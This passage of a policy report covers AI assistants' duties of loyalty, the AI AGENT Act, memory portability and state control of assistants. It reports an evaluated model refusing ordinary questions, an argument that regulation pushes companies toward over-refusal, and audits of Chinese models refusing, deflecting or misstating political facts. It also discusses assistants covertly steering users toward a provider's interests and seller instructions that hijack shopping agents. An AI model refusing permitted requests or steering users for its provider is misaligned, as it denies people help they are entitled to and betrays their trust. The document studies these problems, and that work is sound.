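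Marks thinks courts can start imposing duties of loyalty without new legislation, by examining how a company markets and designs its system and how much users rely on it. They can do this because judges have often found fiduciary relationships in new settings, and his test doesn't depend on the user's control. But this approach would produce rules one lawsuit at a time, and Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users rarely see disloyal steering and usually lose too little to sue.

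Companies could also accept these duties voluntarily in their contracts. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, the consultant Daniel Greenwood (2026) reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None accepted duties of loyalty, and all left users with most of the risk of relying on the answers. But software companies serving law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because otherwise the firm might lose its right to keep clients' communications secret. Greenwood concludes that providers of AI agents could make similar promises. Unlike law firms, however, consumers have so far not refused to buy software without them.

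### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. His office argued in a one-page summary that an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like" way (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The bill would set duties for agents and give users a right to bring their own agent to large platforms.

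The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) calls such an assistant a "custodial user agent", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform for her, within stated limits. She can revoke that authorisation. A platform is large if it has more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The definition covers communications, shopping, social media, personal finance and AI services.

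Users would have a "right of delegation". They could choose one or more agents to manage their interactions, purchases, posts and account settings on a platform, on the same terms as if they did it themselves. The platform would have to do the following:

- maintain an interface for outside agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms
- give competing agents access equivalent to what its own agent gets
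- keep any fees and usage limits in proportion to its costs and risks
- avoid changing the interface in order to shut agents out

A platform could refuse agents that fail its security standards, but it would have to publish those standards through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and report each refusal. The agent's provider would get 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes this as a separate "door" for agents, which makes them easier to identify than if they controlled the user's browser and appeared to be the user.

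The draft gives agents six groups of duties:

| The agent must | Invented example of a breach |
|---|---|
| Protect the user's data | It leaves Ana's bank password where others can read it |
| Not benefit itself at her expense, cause foreseeable harm or act against her instructions or reasonable expectations | It renews a subscription she told it to cancel |
| Use her data only for the service, never for advertising, profiling or sale | It tells advertisers that she is looking for a flat |
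| Act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person | It pays the same bill twice |
| Keep real-time records and show them to her on request | It can't tell her which emails it deleted |
| Get her specific permission before passing its authority to another company's agent | It gives a delivery company's agent access to her account |

Users can't waive these duties. This protects people who accept terms of service without reading them, but it also prevents Ana from knowingly accepting a free agent that uses her data for advertising. The provider must take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and the FTC can hold it responsible for a pattern of violations.

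Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents used the new interfaces. The FTC could let them vouch for themselves at first, and it or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. A certified agent would be presumed to comply unless evidence showed otherwise. A certifier couldn't get most of its revenue from any single provider or platform, but it could get all of it from the industry as a whole, which would give it a reason to be lenient.

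The FTC could remove providers from the register and seek fines, with each affected user counting as a separate violation. A small bias affecting a million people could therefore become expensive, which partly solves the problem of losses too small to sue over. The draft lets users complain to the FTC but gives them no right to sue.

Two details of the draft's wording could cause problems. The ban on self-dealing covers actions that benefit "the custodial user agent", which the draft defines as the software and not the company behind it. The provisions on harm and reasonable expectations would cover many of the cases this ban misses, but a clear ban on benefiting the provider or an advertiser would be safer. The draft also counts a person who runs an agent for herself as a provider, so someone running an open model on her laptop would have to register with the FTC before using the interfaces.

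The official record, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows the bill's referral to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. No progress has been reported since. The main parts of the version introduced in July, as Davis Wright Tremaine describes them, match those of the June draft.

### Gaps and criticisms

The bill leaves open who pays for an agent's honest mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. The bill also doesn't settle when an agent can legally commit its user to a purchase, or how to divide the loss if a seller's hidden instructions cause the agent to buy something. Forcing platforms to admit outside agents may also give attackers another way in.

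Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, broadly welcomes the June draft but thinks parts of it require technology that doesn't exist yet. A log can show what an agent did, but there is no reliable way to record why. When several agents work together, investigators may not be able to trace a bad result to any one of them. She doesn't consider these problems fatal to the draft, because legal requirements can push companies to develop better auditing.

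Her second criticism is that a user's wishes may be unclear to the agent. People shopping for clothes care about price, quality, status and ethics, and these can conflict. If an agent picks an expensive jacket from its provider's own brand, it can be impossible to tell from a log whether it favoured the provider or just misjudged the user's taste.

Goodman also questions the FTC's independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire commissioners of independent agencies. This matters for filters because the FTC's chairman has already warned Google about how Gmail treats Republican fundraising messages, and under the bill his agency could decide whether an assistant that sorts such messages may stay on the register.

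### Loyalty in news and messages

Goodman reads the bill as a law about commerce that leaves platforms free to favour some communications over others. The June draft's wording may cover a little more. Gmail would almost certainly count as a large platform, so if Ana lived in the United States, an outside assistant that read her Gmail would owe her the draft's duties. It might breach them by leaving out the paragraph on contesting the rent. An assistant that read only local news sites would probably owe her no duties under the draft, because those sites are too small.

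Even a broader law would have to define loyalty for news. Disloyalty is clear in some cases, such as when an assistant hides news of its provider's data breach to protect the company.

A fiduciary must tell a client facts that are material to the job, so whether an AI assistant must pass on unwelcome but true news depends on what the user asked it to do. Suppose Ana supports her council's leader, and a reliable news outlet reports that he misled voters. If she asked the assistant to keep her informed about the council, it should include the report, even if she dislikes it. If she asked only for football results, it has no duty to include it. If she said "no bad news about the council", the duty to follow her instructions supports leaving the report out, though a careful assistant would first make sure she understood what she would miss.

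The provider's motive also matters. An assistant that hides the report because happier users stay subscribed puts the provider's revenue ahead of Ana's request to be informed. Jacob Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that a fiduciary assistant should sometimes tell users they are mistaken, even if they then use it less. The duty of loyalty requires this when the provider profits from flattery. When the provider doesn't, the relevant duty is care or obedience, because a ban on conflicts of interest doesn't cover the case.

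Someone also has to decide what is in Ana's interest. Erickson wants assistants to advise users without becoming moral authorities. The assistant he describes might answer a question about vaping but mention the risks. It would consider how severe and likely a harm is and whether it affects other people. He admits that these decisions are difficult and that ideas of a person's best interest differ between cultures.

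Doctors can at least compare a decision with accepted medical practice, but there is no comparable standard for how much local politics a person ought to read. The June draft relies mainly on the user's instructions and "reasonable expectations", which is safer than letting a provider or a judge decide what news is good for her. But this approach works best when the user gives clear instructions. Ana never told her assistant whether she wanted to hear about council finance, so a court would have to guess what a reasonable user expects from a morning briefing.

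### Free speech objections

Balkin proposed information fiduciaries partly to get around the First Amendment, which restricts the US government's power to regulate speech. According to Wetmachine, courts have found that companies have a free speech interest in using customer data for marketing, and the Supreme Court has applied demanding review to a law that singled out marketing uses. Balkin argues that someone who takes on a special relationship accepts limits on what they do with the information. A lawyer, for example, can't claim a free speech right to publish a client's secrets. In *The Relationships between Speech and Conduct*, Bambauer (2016) finds this approach useful but thinks its implications for internet services are limited.

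A duty on summaries raises a further problem because it governs what a company says as well as what it does with data. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court strongly signalled that the First Amendment protects platforms' choices about what to show. A provider could argue that its assistant's choice of stories deserves the same protection. However, the majority expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave online. An assistant that merely carries out Ana's instructions may be closer to those feeds, while one that follows its provider's editorial rules looks more like a newspaper.

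A rule's chances in court would depend largely on what it requires. A ban on taking the landlord's money to shorten his letter would have a reasonable chance, because it targets a payment and applies regardless of what is in the summary. So would a rule that the assistant must follow Ana's instructions, because it leaves the choice of content to her. If the law instead required every summary of a rent increase to explain how to contest it, the government would be choosing the content. Courts would probably demand a compelling reason and a narrowly written rule, and few laws pass that test.

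A general duty to act in users' best interests falls between these examples. A judge could apply it to insurance by comparing prices and cover, but applying it to the report about the council's leader would require a judge, or a politically appointed regulator, to decide whether Ana was worse off for not reading it. Goodman notes that the bill avoids the most serious First Amendment arguments by focusing on commerce. A law about news would probably have to impose a narrower duty than the one a lawyer owes, covering payments, hidden conflicts and disobeyed instructions but not the overall quality of the news selected.

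### Measuring compliance

Greenwood's evaluation, which Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative commissioned, is an early attempt to test whether an agent keeps fiduciary promises. He gave a model a list of duties and a file stating what the user had authorised, such as purchases of up to $200 from approved shops. The model responded to 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. Seven rule-based checks tested for specific behaviour, such as asking for confirmation before a purchase, and a second model judged whether each answer matched the expected response.

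| Test | Passed |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement, consumer scenarios | 33 of 40 |
| Overall judgement, business scenarios | 7 of 7 |
| Resisting conflicts of interest | 3 of 3 |
| Offering a chance to confirm or correct | 47 of 47 |

The result on conflicts of interest matters most for loyalty, but it rests on only three scenarios. An agent that gave in to such conflicts half the time would still pass all three one time in eight. Greenwood corrected an earlier version of the test that had also counted scenarios without any conflict as passes. The perfect score on confirmation is less impressive than it looks, because responses that involved no purchase also passed.

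All seven failures were refusals. When asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the model replied that it was authorised only to carry out transactions, and it refused to recommend a restaurant for much the same reason. One failure is debatable because the model declined to produce a credit report on another person. But the pattern suggests a danger for information filters, because a provider worried about legal liability might train its assistant to withhold useful information.

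Greenwood tested GPT-4o mini, a small model that was well out of date by 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants. He wrote or adapted the scenarios to test particular duties, and they don't represent ordinary use or cover long conversations or deliberate attacks. He also tested a model with written instructions rather than a working product.

None of the published examples tests whether an agent leaves something out of a summary to benefit its provider. A simple test would be to give an assistant many pairs of letters that differ only in whether the sender advertises with the provider, and count how often the summaries omit something the user needs. A regulator could run this test without defining a perfect summary, but the provider would have to let the regulator test the assistant with the provider's real advertising relationships in place.

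## Switching costs, portability and interoperability

Even without a legal duty of loyalty, a provider has a reason to treat its users well if they can easily leave. Suppose Ana, the tenant in the earlier examples, has used one assistant for three years and wants to switch. She can download her old chats and upload them elsewhere. This is portability, the ability to move data and settings from one assistant to another. The old assistant had also learned that she wants housing news first and never reads about sport. If the new one can't use what the old one learned, she has to teach it her preferences again.

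Ana's old assistant could also read her mail and order from her grocer. The new one needs access to both, and the grocer may refuse it. Interoperability is the ability of assistants and services from different companies to work together. Ana needs portability only on the day she switches, but she needs interoperability for as long as she uses the new assistant. Her switching cost is the money, time and accumulated data she still loses by switching. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) adds a psychological cost for people who have confided in an assistant about their relationships or how they cope with difficulties.

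### What a provider gains from a switching cost

The economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer surveyed the theory of switching costs in 2007. Its basic result is that a provider can worsen its service, or raise its price, by up to the user's switching cost before she gains by leaving. If an equally good rival exists and Ana expects to use an assistant for T more months, leaving pays only when:

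monthly loss × T > switching cost

In the following invented figures, Ana values an hour of her time at £15 and looks two years ahead.

| Cost to Ana | Nothing moves | Her preferences move | Preferences and connections move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching her preferences again | £150 | £30 | £30 |
| Reconnecting mail, bank and shops | £30 | £30 | £0 |
| Worse filtering in the first weeks | £60 | £12 | £12 |
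| Total | £240 | £72 | £42 |
| Loss she will tolerate per month | £10 | £3 | £1.75 |

A permanently broken connection matters more than the table shows. If her grocer never lets the new assistant connect and this costs her £5 a month, the tolerable loss in the middle column rises from £3 to £8, however long she plans to stay.

Farrell and Klemperer describe a common pattern of bargains followed by rip-offs. Providers compete hard for new users because locked-in users will be profitable later, so Ana may have had a cheap first year and may not pay more in total. In a growing market, a provider that offers everyone the same terms must also keep those terms attractive to newcomers. But an assistant adapts to each user, so its provider could treat Ana worse than a newcomer without either user knowing.

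Suppose switching assistants would cost Ana the equivalent of £10 a month. Her provider has a reason to exploit this through hidden bias, because a price rise would prompt her to compare rivals. If the assistant steers her to slightly worse insurance and groceries, at a cost of £8 a month, she would lose by leaving even after discovering the bias. Being able to take her preferences with her would lower the cost of switching enough that she would gain by leaving. But if she never notices the bias, she will stay even when switching is free, so portability makes it easier to act on an audit but doesn't replace it. In a fully filtered environment, Ana would also hear about better assistants mainly through the one she might leave.

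### Can learned knowledge move?

Some of what an assistant knows about its user is ordinary text that any other language model can read. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined ChatGPT histories that users had obtained under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and found 2,050 short notes that ChatGPT had saved for later conversations. Kapoor and colleagues worry more about tacit knowledge, which an assistant builds up over years of interactions and which may not appear in any list of facts.

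Ana could export her raw history, export a written profile, or keep her memories outside the assistant from the start. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) compared several forms of memory using 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each. Two small open models, Llama and Qwen, each answered from memories it had written and from memories the other had written.

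| Form of memory | Llama, own | Llama, written by Qwen | Qwen, own | Qwen, written by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | 37.6% | 47.5% | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Records in a fixed format | 84.6% | 84.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Full history, no rewriting | 71.2% | – | 91.1% | – |

Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own, while Qwen did worse with Llama's. The two changes nearly cancel when averaged, so the average would hide the loss for a user who switches from Llama to Qwen. About 80% of the notes' shortfall arose when the model wrote them, so a user who exports a profile depends heavily on how well her old assistant took notes.

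Fixed-format records moved almost perfectly, but the researchers had designed the format around the kinds of facts in the test. Designing one for Ana's taste in news would be much harder. The full history kept everything and also allowed repairs. Qwen used it to rebuild notes that restored at least 90% of normal performance in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama never managed this because it ran out of output space. Neither model succeeded with only the old notes.

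These were small, older models answering questions about coded facts, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. The point about lost evidence is more general, and *MIGRO* (2026) proves a simple version of it. If a summary turns two different histories into the same text, no later model can tell from that text which history was true. Suppose a project's budget was 17, then 18, then 19. No model, however good, can work out the first budget from a profile that keeps only "19".

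MIGRO is a memory system that stays outside the model. It stores exact records with an approximate index, and successive models read the records and add to them. After a change of model, it kept 99.9% of the quality of a memory rebuilt from the full history. Because it works with the model's internal representations, Ana could use it with an open-weight model but not with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription. A folder of text files would be simpler and work with more assistants.

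Even a perfectly copied memory may lead to different behaviour, because models can interpret the same sentence differently. Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026), in *Memory Canonicalization*, give the example of a deadline that moved "only if the client signs off", which leaves unclear whether the client did. They rewrote 176 artificial memories to remove such ambiguities and tested three model families. The models agreed slightly more about emotional tone, but the improvement was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Agreement about facts did not improve significantly either.

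### Import and export tools

Anthropic introduced memory import and export for Claude in 2025. According to Anthropic's help page *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the user pastes a prompt into her old assistant asking it to list everything it remembers about her, then pastes the answer into Claude. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* says this takes less than a minute, but the help page describes imports as experimental and says Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Those details could matter most for an assistant that filters someone's news.

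This method also relies on the old assistant's own account of Ana. The assistant may leave things out, and if it has been favouring its provider's partners, the preferences it lists may include some that it encouraged. Ana should read the list before importing it.

Google followed in March 2026, announcing tools for bringing both memories and chats to Gemini (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). Users can upload up to five ZIP files of chats a day, each up to 5 GB (Google, *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). In April the tools were not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, although European law gives people unusually strong rights to their data. Google was still promoting the tools in November (Google, 2026, *ICYMI*).

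A journalist tried Gemini's import tool for the Tom's Guide article *Google just fixed the biggest problem with leaving ChatGPT*. Her preferred tone and formatting carried over immediately. Her old chats became a searchable archive, but Gemini didn't automatically draw on them, and some nuance was missing. This was one person's impression on launch day. A better test would give the old and new assistants the same week of mail and compare what each left out.

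AI import tools differ in what they accept. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Google and Meta let users import chat files, while Claude accepts a summary of memories. Anthropic lets users download their Claude chats but not import them into another personal Claude account. *換AI不用重教一次！* (蘇, 2026), a Taiwanese guide, covers moving memories, chats and "skills" (reusable instructions) in both directions between Claude and ChatGPT.

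### Telephones as a precedent

Regulators dealt with similar problems in telephone networks. Goodman recounts that in 1968 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that telephone monopolies had to let customers attach outside devices. The case concerned the Carterfone, which connected two-way radios to the phone line. AT&T, the dominant company, had argued that outside equipment could harm the network. After losing, it required customers to rent a protective connecting device from the phone company. The right to connect was much less useful while AT&T set the safety conditions, and the market opened properly only in the late 1970s, when the FCC replaced the rental requirement with its own technical standards and registration scheme. Customers then gained a wide choice of answering machines, fax machines and modems.

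Phone numbers are a precedent for portability. A 1996 law required American landline companies to let customers keep their numbers when they switched, and an FCC rule that took effect in 2003 required the same of mobile companies. The economist Minjung Park estimated that average mobile prices then fell by about 1% for the smallest plans and 7% for the largest. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T cut its margins on toll-free services as those numbers became portable in 1993. Lower switching costs therefore helped even customers who stayed. But a phone number works the same way on every network, and one assistant's notes about a user may be of little use to another assistant.

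### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) has applied to designated "gatekeepers", such as Apple, Google and Meta, since March 2024. They must give users, and companies that users authorise, continuous and free access to the data that users provide or generate. Their messaging services must connect with competitors' services on request, and their operating systems must give outside products the same access to features as the gatekeeper's own products.

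The interoperability rules have had modest results so far. WhatsApp opened to outside messaging apps in Europe in November 2025, starting with two little-known ones, BirdyChat and Haiket. The better-known Signal and Threema had declined to connect because of privacy and security concerns. Goodman notes that the rules have been difficult to enforce against Meta and Apple.

The law lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover, but its duties apply only to services that the European Commission has designated. The Commission's first list of 22 services included no assistant. The law can still help assistants indirectly. In January 2026 the Commission began proceedings to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. The outcome could determine whether another company's assistant can operate Ana's phone as well as Google's does.

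### Disputes over access

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for her. Amazon said that the agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser and entered without permission. Perplexity replied that a user's agent should have the same rights as the user, and that Amazon wanted to keep showing people ads. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' accounts, reasoning that it needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. The AI AGENT Act would give users of large platforms the right to send an agent of their choice.

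From January 2026, Meta barred general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from WhatsApp's interface for businesses, through which people had been messaging them. Its own Meta AI remained on WhatsApp. Meta said the other chatbots strained a system built for companies to talk to their customers. Italy's competition authority had already ordered Meta to suspend the rule, and in February the European Commission said it intended to impose a similar order elsewhere in the European Economic Area. In March, Meta offered to admit competitors in Europe for a year for a fee, though a high enough fee could exclude them as effectively as a ban. Both authorities relied on ordinary competition law rather than the DMA.

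Where companies want to cooperate, shared protocols make connections easier to build. The most common is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation now manages. A shop or mail service that supports MCP can serve many different assistants through one connection, though it can still refuse any of them. MCP doesn't specify a format for recording what an assistant has learned about its user.

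In December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the software company Notion published an open letter, Interoperable Context (2026), calling for people to be able to move documents, instructions and skills from one agent to another. The letter makes an exception for conversation histories, memories and personalisation, which users and platforms may expect to be "kept private within an agent or host platform". For someone like Ana, these probably make up most of the switching cost. Even if the signatories made her connections fully interoperable, her cost in the worked example would fall only from £240 to £210.

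### The case against opening up

The security objection to the AI AGENT Act is just as serious for shared protocols. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that MCP launched without a built-in way to check what an agent is authorised to do, and that such checks are still optional. Where developers omit them, attackers may be able to intercept what agents send. A shop also can't easily distinguish a customer's agent from a thief's if neither identifies itself. This supports requiring agents to identify themselves and meet a published standard, much as the FCC did for telephones, rather than letting Amazon alone decide which of its competitors are safe.

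Portability can also weaken privacy. A jealous partner who picked up Ana's unlocked laptop could export her memories with the same prompt she uses. Her chats also contain other people's secrets, such as a friend's illness, which the friend never agreed to share with a second company. Google says it uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models, though users can delete them. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare agent protocols with early smartphone interfaces, which let apps copy personal data for years before Apple and Google restricted them. Asking for a password before an export and letting users remove sensitive entries would reduce these risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has built a tool to show that people can move chatbot data while preserving privacy.

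Companies also object to free-riding. Amazon pays for its catalogue and warehouses partly with advertising that a shopping agent doesn't view, and WhatsApp bears the cost of carrying a rival's messages. A reasonable fee can address this. The objection is weaker when a new assistant uses the old one's memories, since Ana supplied most of the information herself. But the old provider paid to extract and organise it, and may invest less in doing so if competitors can copy the result. Providers would also have less reason to attract users with cheap or free plans if those users could leave freely. Ana might then pay more in her first year but get better treatment in her fourth.

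## State control over assistants

Ana can switch only to an assistant that her government allows. If the government also influences what every permitted assistant tells her, switching won't help much. State control can take four forms:

| Form | What the government does | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Required assistant | Makes people use a particular assistant | No known case |
| Licensing | Decides which assistants may operate | Yes, in China |
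| Content rules | Decides what assistants may say | Yes, in China |
| Purchasing and informal pressure | Uses contracts, public criticism or the threat of an investigation | Yes, in the United States |

A closed country could have a compulsory assistant that outsiders haven't heard of. Among known cases, Russia comes closest.

### Pre-installed software

Since 2021, Russia has required phones, tablets and computers to carry domestic software. Alice AI, an assistant made by the Russian company Yandex, is on the mandatory list for 2027, according to Meduza's *Yandex's AI assistant could gain expanded permissions on mobile devices* (2026). In August 2026 the Digital Development Ministry published a draft rule for an assistant with access to a phone's apps, notifications and system functions, then withdrew it for revision. The ministry denied wanting to favour one service, according to Открытые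 системы's *На мобильных устройствах может появиться отечественный ИИ-помощник «по умолчанию»* (2026). In a later article, Открытые системы reported that under the draft, users could not have removed the assistant, a restriction that now applies only to the Russian app store, RuStore.

In November, President Vladimir Putin proposed that every mobile operating system in Russia let people choose between AI models, including Russian ones. *Путин предложил пересмотреть на смартфонах окно выбора вариантов ИИ-моделей* (Мамров, 2026) adds that Putin had earlier warned of foreign values being imposed through AI. The proposal is not yet a rule, and *Путин потребовал изменить Android в России* (AndroidInsider.ru, 2026) notes that nobody knows which assistants would appear or whether users could skip the choice. The list would give people more options than a single default if it included Google's Gemini,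 but would be closer to licensing if it included only state-approved assistants.

None of this obliges anyone to use Alice AI. But Russia's messaging app MAX shows how a government can make an app hard to avoid without legally requiring people to use it. Every new phone sold in Russia since September 2025 has come with MAX. Registration is voluntary, according to *Mandatory preinstallation of MAX*, a blog post by the company ateo.digital. However, the app handles payments, digital identity and government services, and the authorities have slowed down its competitor Telegram. The press freedom group CPJ (2026) reports that observers, including Telegram's founder, think the aim is to push people to MAX. MAX had nearly 50 million users by November 2025, according to pro-Kremlin outlets cited in Reporters Without Borders' *the Kremlin’s messaging app Max is building a digital Iron Curtain*. A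 government could promote an assistant in the same way, though Russia has not been shown to do so.

Democracies have tried compulsory apps too. On 28 November 2025, India's government privately told phone makers to install Sanchar Saathi, a state-run cybersecurity app, on new phones within 90 days and to prevent users from deleting it. According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *India rolls back order to preinstall cybersecurity app on smartphones* (2025), the order also required phone makers to add the app to older phones through a software update. Reuters revealed the order on 1 December, and the government scrapped it two days later after what New India Abroad describes as an outcry from politicians, privacy advocates and technology companies.

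The Indian government said the app no longer needed a mandate because 600,000 people had signed up voluntarily in one day (Editorji, *Govt withdraws mandatory pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi app on mobile phones*, 2025). The outcry seems a likelier reason. Sanchar Saathi isn't an assistant, and its stated purpose was to fight fraud. Still, the government tried privately to put an app on people's phones that they couldn't delete, and it backed down because the press and the opposition could object.

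North Korea goes much further. In 2025 the BBC and Daily NK, a Seoul news outlet, examined a phone smuggled out of the country. It took a screenshot every five minutes and stored it in a folder the user couldn't open, according to CircleID's *Smuggled phone reveals North Korea’s regime captures user screens every five minutes*. It also changed "South Korea" to "Puppet State" when someone typed it, and connected only to a closed national network (NDTV's *Smuggled North Korean Phone Reveals Extreme Censorship, Surveillance* (2025)). The reports describe no AI assistant, but a state that controls both the phone and the network can filter and watch nearly everything without one.

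### China's licences and content rules

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. They must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies have to screen out illegal content and retrain their models where necessary. The regulator checks their work and can fine them or shut them down.

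China has many AI assistants despite its licensing rules. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to the think tank CEIAS. A user could switch among hundreds of them, but all follow the same political rules. Competition may discourage a company from favouring its advertisers, but it offers little protection against a rule that binds every competitor.

These rules also give companies a reason to block more than the law demands. The earlier arithmetic for spam filters applies in reverse. Suppose a needless refusal costs the company 1 unit and a forbidden answer costs F units. If a question has probability p of leading to a forbidden answer, refusing is cheaper when:

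p > 1 / (1 + F)

If giving a forbidden answer would hurt a company 99 times as much as refusing an acceptable question, the company should refuse any question with more than a 1% chance of producing a forbidden answer. Such caution might explain why DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model, refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall. They suspect it refused because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong.

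### What audits of Chinese models found

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, each in 100 separate conversations. The questions covered protests, dissidents and other subjects that China has censored, along with 30 less sensitive topics. The table shows the results for questions in Chinese:

| Model | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
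| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0% to 3% | 6% to 10% |

The difference in refusals is large, but only DeepSeek's error rate clearly stands out among the exact figures. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Other answers left out key facts. One about internet censorship said that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" and didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.

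Censored training data doesn't seem to fully explain why the Chinese models refused more often than the American ones. Models trained on Chinese text might lack information that censors removed from the internet years ago, but then the Chinese models should have done much better in English. All the models refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups of models also shrank on less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering questions. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predates the Measures, refused least. Pan and Xu caution that none of this proves the law caused the refusals, since ChatGLM also came from a university and might differ for that reason.

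Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a better-controlled test on newer models, including Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the names of the cities and the government. These are the refusal rates in English:

| Where the developers are based | Request about China | About a foreign democracy | About a fictional place |
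|---|---|---|---|
| China (four models) | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| United States (four models) | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels. General caution about politics can't explain the difference, because the activity was the same.

The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilise other people more often than requests to express an opinion (60% against 33%). The gap remained when the cause was pro-government, with refusal rates of 54% and 24%. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could mobilise people. The models were less selective than the censors, however, and refused 42% of requests for criticism that didn't call on anyone to act. They could usually distinguish such criticism from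 calls to act, since three of the four models labelled 95% of these requests correctly when asked to classify them instead of helping with them.

About 23% of the models' political answers in Chinese were deflections, such as vague advice or a referral to official channels, compared with 2% in English. An auditor who counted only outright refusals would miss these. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, likewise found few outright refusals but many cases in which the model's visible reasoning contained information that its final answer left out, especially on questions about the Chinese government.

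Russian models may have similar limits. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found very high refusal rates in the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT for questions in Russian about political figures. But it counted some answers as refusals when the model only said it didn't know the person. Refusal rates also varied by language in models from democratic countries (the French model Mistral refused most often in Arabic), so a high rate in one language doesn't prove government influence.

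### Purchasing and pressure in the United States

In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order, Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), says developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them. A company can comply by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. A company that breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay for removing the model. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) put the order into practice that December. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on including the principles in all new orders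 for language models.

The American order is much weaker than China's system. An American company that rejects its terms loses federal customers, while a Chinese company that rejects the Measures can lose its right to operate. The American order is also public, and it states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. It responds to real failures, such as a model that changed the race of historical figures in the pictures it generated.

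But the order isn't itself neutral. The only "dogma" it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of the problem. A cautious vendor might worry about a model that explains the evidence for systemic racism, even if the explanation is truthful. The order doesn't cover the assistant that Ana would use at home, but a company that trains one model for all its customers may find it cheapest to meet the government's requirements for everyone. A later president could use the same power to favour different views.

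Governments can also pressure companies without buying anything, as the Federal Trade Commission did in its letter to Google about Gmail's spam filter. A company might change its filter to avoid the expense of an investigation, even if it expected to win in court.

### The chokepoint argument

A chokepoint is a single place through which information must pass and where someone can block, alter or watch it. The fear that assistants will become chokepoints for governments rests on four premises:

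1. Nearly all of a person's information passes through one assistant.
2. The state can command the company that runs it.
3. The user can't see what the assistant leaves out.
4. The user's questions reveal what she intends to do.

If all four are true, a government can keep people from learning about a protest and find out who was thinking of joining it. Governments can already do some of this through internet providers and app stores:

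| | Internet provider | App store | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes through it | All of a customer's internet traffic | Apps, but not websites | Whatever the user leaves to it |
| Smallest thing it can usually remove | A website | An app | A sentence |
| What the user notices | A page that won't load | A missing app | Often nothing |
| What it can record | Sites visited | Apps installed | Questions, plans and reasons |

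A state can still block more information through internet providers than through AI assistants, because few people get most of their news from AI and most can open a website without asking an assistant. People would get all their information through a single assistant only in a fully filtered environment, but they move closer to that as they stop opening their inboxes and visiting news sites.

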